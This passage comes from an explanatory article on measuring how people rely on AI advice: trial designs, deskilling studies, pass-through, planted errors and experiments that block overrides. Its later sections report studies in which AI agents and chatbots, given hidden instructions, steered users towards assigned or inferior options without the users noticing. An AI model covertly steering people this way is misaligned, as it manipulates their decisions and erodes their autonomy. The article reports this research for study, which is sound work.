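To estimate all four effects, some people must start using the adviser late and others must lose it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which randomizes decision-makers to start and stop dates. (The more familiar stepped wedge trial has only staggered starts.) With three periods, there are six groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
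|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never | – | – | – |
| Start in 2 | – | Advice | Advice |
| Start in 3 | – | – | Advice |
| Stop after 1 | Advice | – | – |
| Stop after 2 | Advice | Advice | – |

In period 3, the global effect is the difference between "always" and "never". The immediate effect is the difference between "start in 3" and "never", and the habituation effect is the difference between "always" and "start in 3". The skilling effect is the difference between "stop after 2" and "never". In period 2, "stop after 2" still counts as "always" and "start in 3" as "never", because neither has switched yet.

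To estimate the global effect in period 3 equally well, the double wedge needs roughly two and a half times as many people as a trial that splits everyone equally between "always" and "never". With three periods, the paper's formula for dividing up the decision-makers puts about 22% of them in the "never" group and 19% in "always". Only these 41% contribute to the estimate, whereas the equal split would use everyone.

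The double wedge removes the bias of randomizing by case but leaves more random error. Using simulations of growing deference, Wang and Baiocchi calculated how many decision-makers a study needs before the double wedge estimates the average global effect more accurately than randomizing by case. It needs about 175 if constant exposure raises the chance of agreeing with the AI by 20 percentage points, about 830 if the increase is 10 points, and about 3,700 if it is 5 points. Few organizations have that many people making the same kind of decision.

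With a small staff, it is often best to randomize people to have the adviser throughout or not at all. This gives an unbiased estimate of the global effect, as long as colleagues don't influence each other, but it cannot split that effect into its parts. A compromise is to run this trial until the last period, then give the adviser to some of the control group and take it away from some of the treated group. The final period then provides estimates of all four effects, and the earlier periods use everyone's data to estimate the global effect.

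The last period should be short. The framework assumes one decision per period, so a new user's first period with the AI covers only their first use. If the period lasts a month and covers 80 applications, the new users will have started to habituate before it ends. The framework also assumes that people don't prepare for a change they know is coming, for instance by writing down the AI's rules of thumb before they lose access. Finally, it assumes that the AI stays the same throughout, but language models may change because their suppliers update them and some adapt to each user.

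### Most trials do not look for these changes

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some people received advice more than once. Only 51 trials (19%) examined whether the advice's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it. An AI tool did the searching and screening, and one researcher checked the extracted data and corrected this classification for 36 trials. The count is therefore approximate, but a few errors would not change the conclusion that most trials did not examine these effects.

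Not all of the other 223 trials are biased. Of the 274, 189 randomized decision-makers, and 124 of those kept each person in the same condition throughout. Such a trial can measure the global effect correctly for the period it covers. But the median trial in the review had only 28 decisions per person, and three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used invented cases, so they provide little evidence of how people will use the hundredth piece of advice in their own jobs. The 52 trials that randomized individual decisions also have the problem that each person worked under both conditions.

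### Skill without the AI

The skilling effect matters most to an organization that may have to work without its adviser because of an outage or a cancelled contract. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of this effect at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024. Of the 573 consultants who began the trial, 487 completed it. Most had little or no coding experience. One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and brief training in how to use it. The other received training in how to use ordinary web resources, such as the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

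Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute data science tasks, designed so that GPT-4 could not solve them alone. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better than the group that had not.

ChatGPT therefore greatly improved what the consultants could do that day, but there was no sign that they learned more than they would have from the web. They had little data science skill to lose, and Wiles and colleagues did not find that they had lost any, so this is not evidence of deskilling. The test had only five questions and followed about three hours of work, so it could easily have missed a small difference and cannot show what happens over months.

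The experiment also suggests that people may not learn by themselves when an AI errs. According to an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, the researchers asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve certain problems. For the four it could not solve, consultants who had just used ChatGPT rated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

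Losing an existing skill is a different risk. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the tool was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

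Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rate fell in all four centres. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less attentive when it is off.

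This is weaker evidence than the consultants' trial because nobody randomized who was exposed to AI. It is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres more capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier.

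The researchers adjusted for patients' sex and for whether they were over 60, and the decline remained. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4% before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had made the doctors worse in the control examinations. This is the same error as in the invented example where a trial reported 6 points instead of 2. However, if the patients had changed, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, and the fair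 comparison would be between examinations in the same months. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

Later evidence is more reassuring but no more conclusive. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

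| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the study measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. But the inexperienced doctors took an average of about a year and a half to get from the first phase to the last. They would probably have improved over that time anyway, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

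A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the study covered a single centre and that its researchers included developers of the AI. The study was observational too, so it has the same difficulty with changes over time.

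Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials to settle the question. In the simplest kind, half the doctors use AI first and then work without it, while the other half do the reverse. Measuring the skilling effect also requires a group that never has the AI, because in the second period every doctor in the simplest design has either just lost the AI or just received it.

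## Detecting when people follow bad advice

People who lose skill by working with an AI may also get worse at noticing its mistakes. To detect this, an organization has to measure reliance, meaning how much the advice changes people's decisions.

### Agreement and weight of advice

The rate at which people agree with an AI overstates how much they rely on it, because they would often have made the same decision anyway. In the 1,000 cases described earlier, the caseworker agrees with the AI in 750 before seeing any advice. If the caseworker then accepts the AI's answer in 60% of the 250 disagreements, the advice changes 150 decisions, and the two agree in 900 cases, or 90%.

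When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, as Logg and colleagues did:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a caseworker puts a family's risk of eviction at 20%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the caseworker settles on 30%, the weight on the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if the caseworker ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. For yes-or-no decisions, the closest equivalent is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it contradicts their first answer.

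The measure works badly when the advice is close to the caseworker's first estimate. If the caseworker starts at 20%, the AI says 22%, and the caseworker moves to 25%, the weight is 2.5. If the AI's estimate is also 20%, the formula divides by zero. Analysts have to leave such cases out, even though the AI's confirmation may have stopped the caseworker from thinking further.

The same average weight can also result from very different habits. It is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway towards the advice, but also if half the staff copy it and the other half ignore it. The staff who copy it will pass on even its worst errors in full. The right weight also depends on the case. A weight of 0.25 is too low when the AI has much more information than the caseworker, and too high when its estimate is badly wrong.

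### Why the content of the advice should be random

Calculating the weight of advice requires people to give an answer before they see the advice, and asking for one can change how they behave. A caseworker who has to write down an estimate must study the file before seeing the AI's estimate, which they might not otherwise do. They may also be reluctant to change their estimate once they have written it down. Both effects would make people rely on the AI less in the trial than in daily work, where the advice is often on the screen when they open the case. Some people may instead enter a careless first answer because they know they can change it, which would make them seem more reliant on the AI than they are.

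The city can test whether asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice changes how much they rely on it, by asking in only a random half of cases. If final decisions are closer to the AI's advice in the cases where people weren't asked, asking has reduced reliance.

A second difficulty is that people may change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. Suppose caseworkers first estimate a risk of 20%, but would raise it to 30% just from rereading the file. The city randomly gives them an AI estimate of either 60% or 10%, and they move a fifth of the way from 30% towards the AI's estimate.

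| | AI's estimate is 60% | AI's estimate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 20% | 20% |
| Answer after rereading, without advice | 30% | 30% |
| Final answer | 36% | 26% |
| Weight of advice | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Caseworkers who saw the AI's estimate of 60% and those who saw 10% responded to the AI in the same way, although the weight of advice makes it look as if the first group trusted it and the second did the opposite of what it advised. The right calculation compares the two groups' final answers, which differ by 10 points because of advice that differed by 50, so the advice had an influence of 10/50, or 0.2. Rereading the file raises both groups' answers equally, so it doesn't affect this comparison.

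This fraction is called pass-through, and it is the cleanest measure of reliance because chance alone determines which advice people get. Measuring it doesn't require a first answer, although having one makes the estimate more precise. An organization can't hand out bad advice at random in real cases, but it can randomize between two reasonable recommendations.

### Two recommendations for the same pension

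*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each employee divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise the allocation. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

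Each participant saw one of two recommendations, assigned at random. Both came from OpenAI models given the same product information in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo recommended an aggressive portfolio with half the money in two high-risk products, while GPT-4o recommended a conservative one spread over ten products. The aggressive portfolio had an expected return 3.1 percentage points higher but was much more volatile. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI, but not which one.

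To calculate pass-through, the researchers placed every portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). If there were only one risky product, and the recommendations put 10% and 50% of the money in it, a portfolio with 30% would score 0.5. For eleven products the score is

*a*(*p*) = (*r*ᴬ − *r*ᶜ) · (*p* − *r*ᶜ) / ‖*r*ᴬ − *r*ᶜ‖²

where *p* is the list of a participant's eleven percentages and *r*ᴬ and *r*ᶜ are the aggressive and conservative recommendations. The formula measures how far the portfolio lies along the line from one recommendation to the other.

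People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up 0.37 higher on this scale than those who saw the conservative one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.43. The gap between the two groups' portfolios was therefore 37% of the gap between the recommendations. About a fifth of participants changed nothing. Of those who made changes, 95% moved towards the advice, and on average they went about halfway.

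Some participants also received a short explanation of the recommendation. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many people misjudged how their own choice compared with the AI's. After the task, 27% said that their first portfolio had offered a higher return at lower risk than the AI's, which was true of only 3%. Those who said this revised their portfolios as much as everyone else, but moved less toward the advice. This is only a correlation, and they may have formed the belief afterwards to justify their decision.

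The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving the return they could expect for that risk. Neither recommendation was clearly wrong, since an aggressive portfolio suits some savers and a conservative one suits others. But the experiment shows that a person's retirement savings can depend on which model they ask. They can also depend on chance, because a single model's advice can vary. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times, its most common portfolio came up only 16 times.

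### An AI agent with an assigned preference

An AI agent carries out work with many steps, so it has more opportunities to influence a decision than an AI that answers a single question. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

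Participants spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They estimated how much an advisory programme had raised farms' productivity, then recommended whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists five decisions in this work on which competent analysts could disagree.

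| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | By their level of productivity after adjusting for other differences, or by how much it changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative, or only those in the programme |
| How to average the results | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more |
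| What to recommend | Extend the programme, or end it |

For each decision, a virtual coin toss determined which option the participant's agent would favour. An instruction hidden from participants told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the agent's preference determines the choice in 72% of cases. (This assumes that nobody picks an option just to contradict the agent.)

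The 72% figure is about twice the pass-through in the pension experiment, although it counts whole decisions instead of partial moves. One possible reason is that the pension savers had already made a choice when they saw the advice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. The analysts were also new to agriculture, and they could discuss their choices with the agent at length.

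Having an opinion only partly protected participants from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with a side they had already taken, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

Researchers would not have detected this influence from participants' own accounts. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the AI agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned it in any answer. People can also be unaware of influence that doesn't come from AI. In an older experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, researchers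 manipulated property prices and found that this influenced estate agents as strongly as students. The students admitted being influenced, but most of the estate agents denied it.

The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and nearly a third of participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after 17 people had already started, but 86% is so far from 50% that different choices of analysis are unlikely to explain the difference.

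A more important limitation is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might set out both options, and people might then follow it less often. But an ordinary agent still has preferences. In a separate test without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

### Deference when neither option is wrong

Both options in each of the four analytical decisions were defensible, so the decisions could not produce overreliance, which requires wrong advice. An analyst with no strong view who goes along with a competent agent has not made a mistake and may have saved time for harder questions. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

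The agent may even have improved the work overall. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, while the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This evidence is weaker than the main result. All 50 people in the randomized trial had the agent, so the analyses without AI must have come from outside the trial, and the people who did them may have differed in other ways.

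Deference can still cause problems when there is no right answer. If five analysts study the same question separately and agree, their employer will be more confident than if only one had studied it. But if all five followed the same agent, their agreement adds little evidence, because the agent probably recommended the same options to each of them.

Defensible analytical choices can also determine the conclusion. For instance, a programme that persuades farmers to buy more fertilizer could raise yields per hectare but not yields per dollar spent. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the final recommendations from the four coin tosses for the analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. The agent's preference about the recommendation itself shifted people's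 choices by only 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

One of the planned tests came closer to measuring overreliance. The cooperative's board wanted to extend the programme only if it raised productivity by at least about 3–4%, so each analyst's estimate of the effect implied a recommendation. The agent's preference was associated with a 23-percentage-point increase in recommendations that contradicted the analyst's own estimate. Such recommendations would be real mistakes, but with so few participants, the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

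### Planting errors where the right answer is known

To measure overreliance, researchers need cases with a known right answer and AI advice that is wrong in a random selection of them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by just over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered the same share by almost 30 points.

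Bad advice therefore hurt more than good advice helped. If the chatbot promoted the better fund in a share *q* of cases, and people did not learn to distrust it, the average effect would be roughly 20*q* − 30(1 − *q*) points. This is positive only when *q* is above 0.6, so a chatbot that was right half the time would leave people worse off than if they had no advice. People followed the chatbot just as much when told it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

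Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that Sabour, Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in a 233-person trial published in *PNAS*. Participants rated four options for a hypothetical decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI. Some talked to a neutral adviser and others to one with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. The hidden instructions shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend.

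In the financial scenarios, 87% of people who talked to an adviser with hidden instructions called it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those who talked to a neutral adviser. A satisfaction survey would therefore have given little warning of the bad advice. But the advisers in both experiments actively promoted the bad option, and in Sabour and colleagues' trial they also had participants' personality profiles, so advice that is simply mistaken may be less persuasive.

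Planted errors can also show whether people treat an AI's mistakes differently from a person's. In a trial reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. The trial randomly varied whether the mark was labelled as a person's or an AI's, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. Without the human label for comparison, researchers would not know whether experts who left the AI's mark unchanged trusted the AI or would have missed the error anyway.

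Measuring underreliance requires a similar point of comparison. *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (DIW Berlin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners assessed a patient's risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their assessment less than an equally informative rapid test did. This suggests that they gave the AI too little weight, though they may have given the test too much.

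The city could run this kind of trial on closed applications with known outcomes, so that nobody loses help because of a planted error. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes similar exercises. Suppose caseworkers get 80% of these cases right without advice, 92% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Per 100 cases, correct advice then prevents 12 of the 20 errors they would otherwise make (60%), while wrong advice leads them to get 20 of the 80 cases they would otherwise get right wrong (25%).

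These two percentages are *a* and *b* in the earlier formula for the 1,000 cases, and the trial provides them without requiring a first answer. Accuracy with the AI would be 80 + 15 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.25, or 86.5%.

Poorly chosen planted errors can bias the estimate. If they are more obvious than the AI's real mistakes, caseworkers will seem better at catching mistakes than they are. If they are too frequent, caseworkers may become suspicious and reject good advice. Caseworkers may also be less careful with closed cases than with open ones, or more careful because they know they are being tested.

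### A consulting task beyond the AI's ability

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a task that the AI gets wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) did this with 758 workers at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They measured participants' ability with a first task, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

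On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those without it. But on a complex management problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution.

The group without AI shows how many consultants would have solved the problem on their own. Some consultants in the AI group may have solved it only because GPT-4 helped them, which would offset some of the cases where it misled others. The drop in correct solutions is therefore a minimum estimate of how often GPT-4 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

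The consultants could not easily avoid this, because the problem looked like the ones GPT-4 could solve. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because two tasks that seem equally difficult to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. Professional experience helps people judge how hard a task is for a colleague, but it may not help them much in judging how hard it is for an AI.

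Senior consultants designed the tasks to resemble their firm's daily work, and the firm uses some of them to screen job applicants. But the tasks were not live projects, so no client lost money on a wrong answer. On a real project, a colleague or the client might have noticed the mistake. The researchers also picked the problem because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result does not show how often AI misleads consultants in normal work. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and may well solve this problem, but they will fail at others, and users may find it just as hard to tell which ones.

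### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

The best evidence of harm in real work comes from *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a field experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including farms, restaurants, clothes shops and internet cafés. According to Columbia Business School, where co-author David Holtz works, half of the owners received a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp, and the other half received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. Researchers surveyed both groups' revenues and profits over about two and a half months.

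On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues or profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average close to zero can hide large gains and losses like these.

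Business advice rarely has a known right answer, so the researchers could not count how often owners followed wrong advice. Instead, they looked for where strong and weak performers began to differ. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Weak performers were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can lower revenue or raise costs without solving the underlying problem. Strong performers tended to choose suggestions that suited their business.

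This explanation is plausible, and it matches the 1,000 cases, where the best results came from accepting the right advice rather than more advice. But nobody randomized which suggestions the owners followed. Weak businesses may have cut prices because they urgently needed customers, or because they could not afford anything else. Researchers could test the explanation directly by randomly giving some owners an assistant that leaves out generic advice. If the explanation is right, weak performers should do better with that assistant.

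"Worse" here means worse than the training guides. The guides may have helped weak businesses, so the assistant could have been less useful than the guides without doing harm.

Estimates for subgroups are also less certain than the average effect. If half the owners count as weak performers, each subgroup has only 320 people. With a single measurement of each business, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) would be about 0.08 standard deviations for the average effect, 0.11 for the effect in one subgroup, and 0.16 for the difference between the two subgroups. The experiment found a difference of just over 0.20, which would be too small to distinguish from chance with a standard error that large. The researchers could get more precise estimates because they surveyed owners repeatedly and knew how each business had performed before. Still, measuring a difference between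 two equal subgroups as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people.

Subgroup results are more convincing if the researchers chose the subgroups in advance. Even a real difference between strong and weak performers does not show that skill causes it, since strong businesses may also have more cash or better locations.

Strong performers do not always benefit more, either. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the aid. Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, but an organization should not assume that its best staff are safe from bad advice.

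## Testing whether people should be free to override the AI

Organizations usually protect themselves against bad advice by letting people reject it, but people also reject good advice. In the 1,000 cases described earlier, the caseworker who reached 83% accuracy overrode the AI 100 times and was right only 40 times, so a ban on overrides would have raised accuracy by 2 points, to the AI's 85%. The caseworker who reached 90% was right in 80 of 110 overrides, and the same ban would have lowered accuracy by 5 points.

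An override can add information that the AI lacks. For example, a store manager may know that roadworks will keep customers away next week. But an override can also reflect overconfidence or an outdated rule of thumb, and some people override the AI because their goals differ from the organization's.

If the decision is a number, a manager with good information can still make it worse by adjusting it too far. Suppose an algorithm's sales forecast is 20 units too high. Cutting it by 30 improves it, leaving it 10 too low, but cutting it by 50 leaves it 30 too low. An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error.

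Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in the web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, extend this to many forecasts. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the manager's adjustment, the variance of the error after adjustment is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Adjusting always adds the second term, var(η). The total falls only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η), so managers must cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough to outweigh the noise they add.

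Many forecasters may not make good use of relevant information that an algorithm lacks. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found only weak evidence that people did this when they adjusted forecasts. They seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead, although their downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved the forecasts.

### Blocking overrides at random

To test whether overrides help, an organization can let people propose them as usual, then randomly choose which ones take effect. Simply comparing cases that people overrode with cases they left alone would not show whether overrides help, because people override in unusual cases. Suppose managers propose new prices for 1,000 products and the company blocks a random 500 of the changes. If the products with blocked changes earn an average of $52 each and the other 500 earn $50, the overrides reduced earnings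 by an average of $2 per product.

Managers should not know in advance which overrides will be blocked, or they may put less thought into those. The analysis should focus on cases where someone proposed an override. If people override the AI in 7% of cases, an average over all cases mostly reflects the other 93%, where a ban has no direct effect.

A company can easily justify such a trial for prices or stock. In a clinic or a rent-assistance office, blocking a good override could seriously harm someone. The city could instead have a second caseworker decide a random half of proposed overrides, though this would test the value of a second opinion rather than a ban on overrides.

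### Two inventory experiments with opposite results

Two field experiments in car parts retail tested whether merchants should be able to change what an algorithm does. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions, and their overrides reduced profitability. In the 2025 experiment, merchants could change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, and their changes increased profitability.

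| | Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) | Kesavan and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The tool's decisions | The forecasts fed into the algorithm |
| Effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where merchants helped most | Products in the growth stage | High-margin products, products with little sales history, and parts from large suppliers |
| Where they did harm | Mature and declining products | Some low-margin products |

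The most interesting explanation is that the merchants intervened at different steps of the decision. Deciding how much to stock involves predicting how many parts customers will want, then weighing the profit from a sale against the cost of keeping unsold parts. A merchant may know something useful about demand but be bad at the second step. A merchant who changes only the forecast leaves that step to the algorithm.

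Laboratory evidence supports this. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes Flicker's method, which corrects managers' forecasts for bias and calculates the order from them. Across eight experiments, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and algorithms working without the managers' knowledge.

The two experiments may also have covered different mixes of products. In both, merchants helped with products in the growth stage, presumably because an algorithm has little sales history to learn from, so a retailer with many new products would benefit more from their judgement. But only 521 of the 17,476 products in the 2025 experiment were in that stage. Merchants also raised profits on established products with high margins, so the mix of products can't be the whole explanation.

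The first tool may have been better than the second algorithm, leaving less for merchants to correct. The merchants may also have differed in skill or in how much time they had. One company could separate these explanations by randomly dividing its products into three groups, in which merchants can change nothing, only the forecast, or only the final order. Until someone does this, it remains a plausible hypothesis that letting people adjust forecasts works better than letting them adjust decisions.

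### Why forecast accuracy was a poor guide to profit

The merchants in the 2025 experiment made the forecasts more accurate overall. In the formula above, their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance of the error, but the covariance term removed 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,768. Accuracy and profit did not always move together, however, so the better forecasts may not fully explain how the merchants raised profits.

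Kesavan and colleagues compared squared forecast error, scaled by the number of stores, for products with high and low gross margins. On the high-margin half, the error was 2.55 under automation and 1.81 when merchants could adjust the forecast. On the low-margin half, it was 2.18 under automation and 2.69 with adjustments, though chance could explain that increase. Averaged over all products, the error was only about 5% lower with adjustments, because worse forecasts for low-margin products, which hardly mattered to profit, partly offset the improvement on high-margin products.

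The contrast is sharper for established products, where the average error was almost identical with and without adjustments (2.25 and 2.26), yet merchants' adjustments raised profits on the high-margin half. Adjustments also raised profits more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, with no detectable difference in how much they improved the forecasts. For growing products, however, accuracy was a good guide to profit. Adjustments cut the error from 5.98 to 2.35 and raised profits substantially.

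Two errors of the same size can also have very different costs, which a measure of accuracy doesn't reflect. Suppose a store stocks exactly what it forecasts, and a part earns $40 if it sells and costs $2 to keep if it doesn't. If demand is 10, forecasts of 8 and 12 are both off by two units, but the first loses $80 from two missed sales, while the second costs $4 to keep two unsold parts.

The retailer did not need merchants to review every product, because most of the profit came from a few. The 10% of products with the highest gross margins in the previous year brought in 62% of the total margin, and adjustments to them produced about two-thirds of the profit gain. Adjustments to the top 30% produced 107% of the gain, because adjustments to the other 70% reduced profit on balance. If the pattern held in later years, a retailer that limited adjustments to the top 30% could save most of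 the merchants' time and earn slightly more.

### Zalando's two pricing experiments

The fashion retailer Zalando tested a way to pick out bad overrides in advance. Each week its algorithm chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who know the fashion market well, can override the algorithm's price, but only to lower it. An override sets the same discount in every country. During the period studied, overrides applied to about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue.

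*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked overrides at random. The managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not change their behaviour in response. Both experiments randomized groups of similar products rather than individual products, because a customer put off by the price of one pair of boots may buy a similar pair instead.

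The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers ranked overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, and included only the worse half. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group.

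| Effect of blocking overrides | Revenue | Profit | 95% confidence interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: overrides predicted to be worse | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all products | −4% | −4% | −9% to +2% |
| Second experiment: only products with overrides | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| – overrides predicted to be worse | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
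| – overrides predicted to be better | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

In the first experiment, blocking the managers' discounts raised prices by roughly a third. Customers bought far less, but the company's profit on these products rose by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because the starting profit was small. When the researchers split the products in two by predicted quality, one half lost money under the managers' prices and the other half made a profit, so total profit was close to zero and even a modest gain in euros would be a large percentage increase.

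The researchers had selected the overrides most likely to fail, so the experiment can show only that the company gains by blocking overrides of that kind, not that managers are bad at pricing. If Zalando had tested nothing else, it might have banned all overrides, including the good ones.

In the second experiment, a complete ban on overrides reduced revenue by 38% among products with overrides and had no statistically significant effect on their profit. Across the whole assortment, the fall in revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. But blocking the overrides that the ranking had predicted to be better reduced profit by about a third, so some of the managers' discounts were clearly worth having.

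The obvious policy is to block the overrides predicted to do poorly and allow the rest. The first experiment tested this directly, since it left the better half alone. In the second experiment, blocking the worse half raised profit by only 11%, which was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but the estimate is also far below 237%. Part of that gap comes from the different starting points, but the experiments also differed in their countries, season and overrides. Zalando has good evidence that its ranking separates better overrides from worse ones, but is much less certain how much it would earn by using the ranking.

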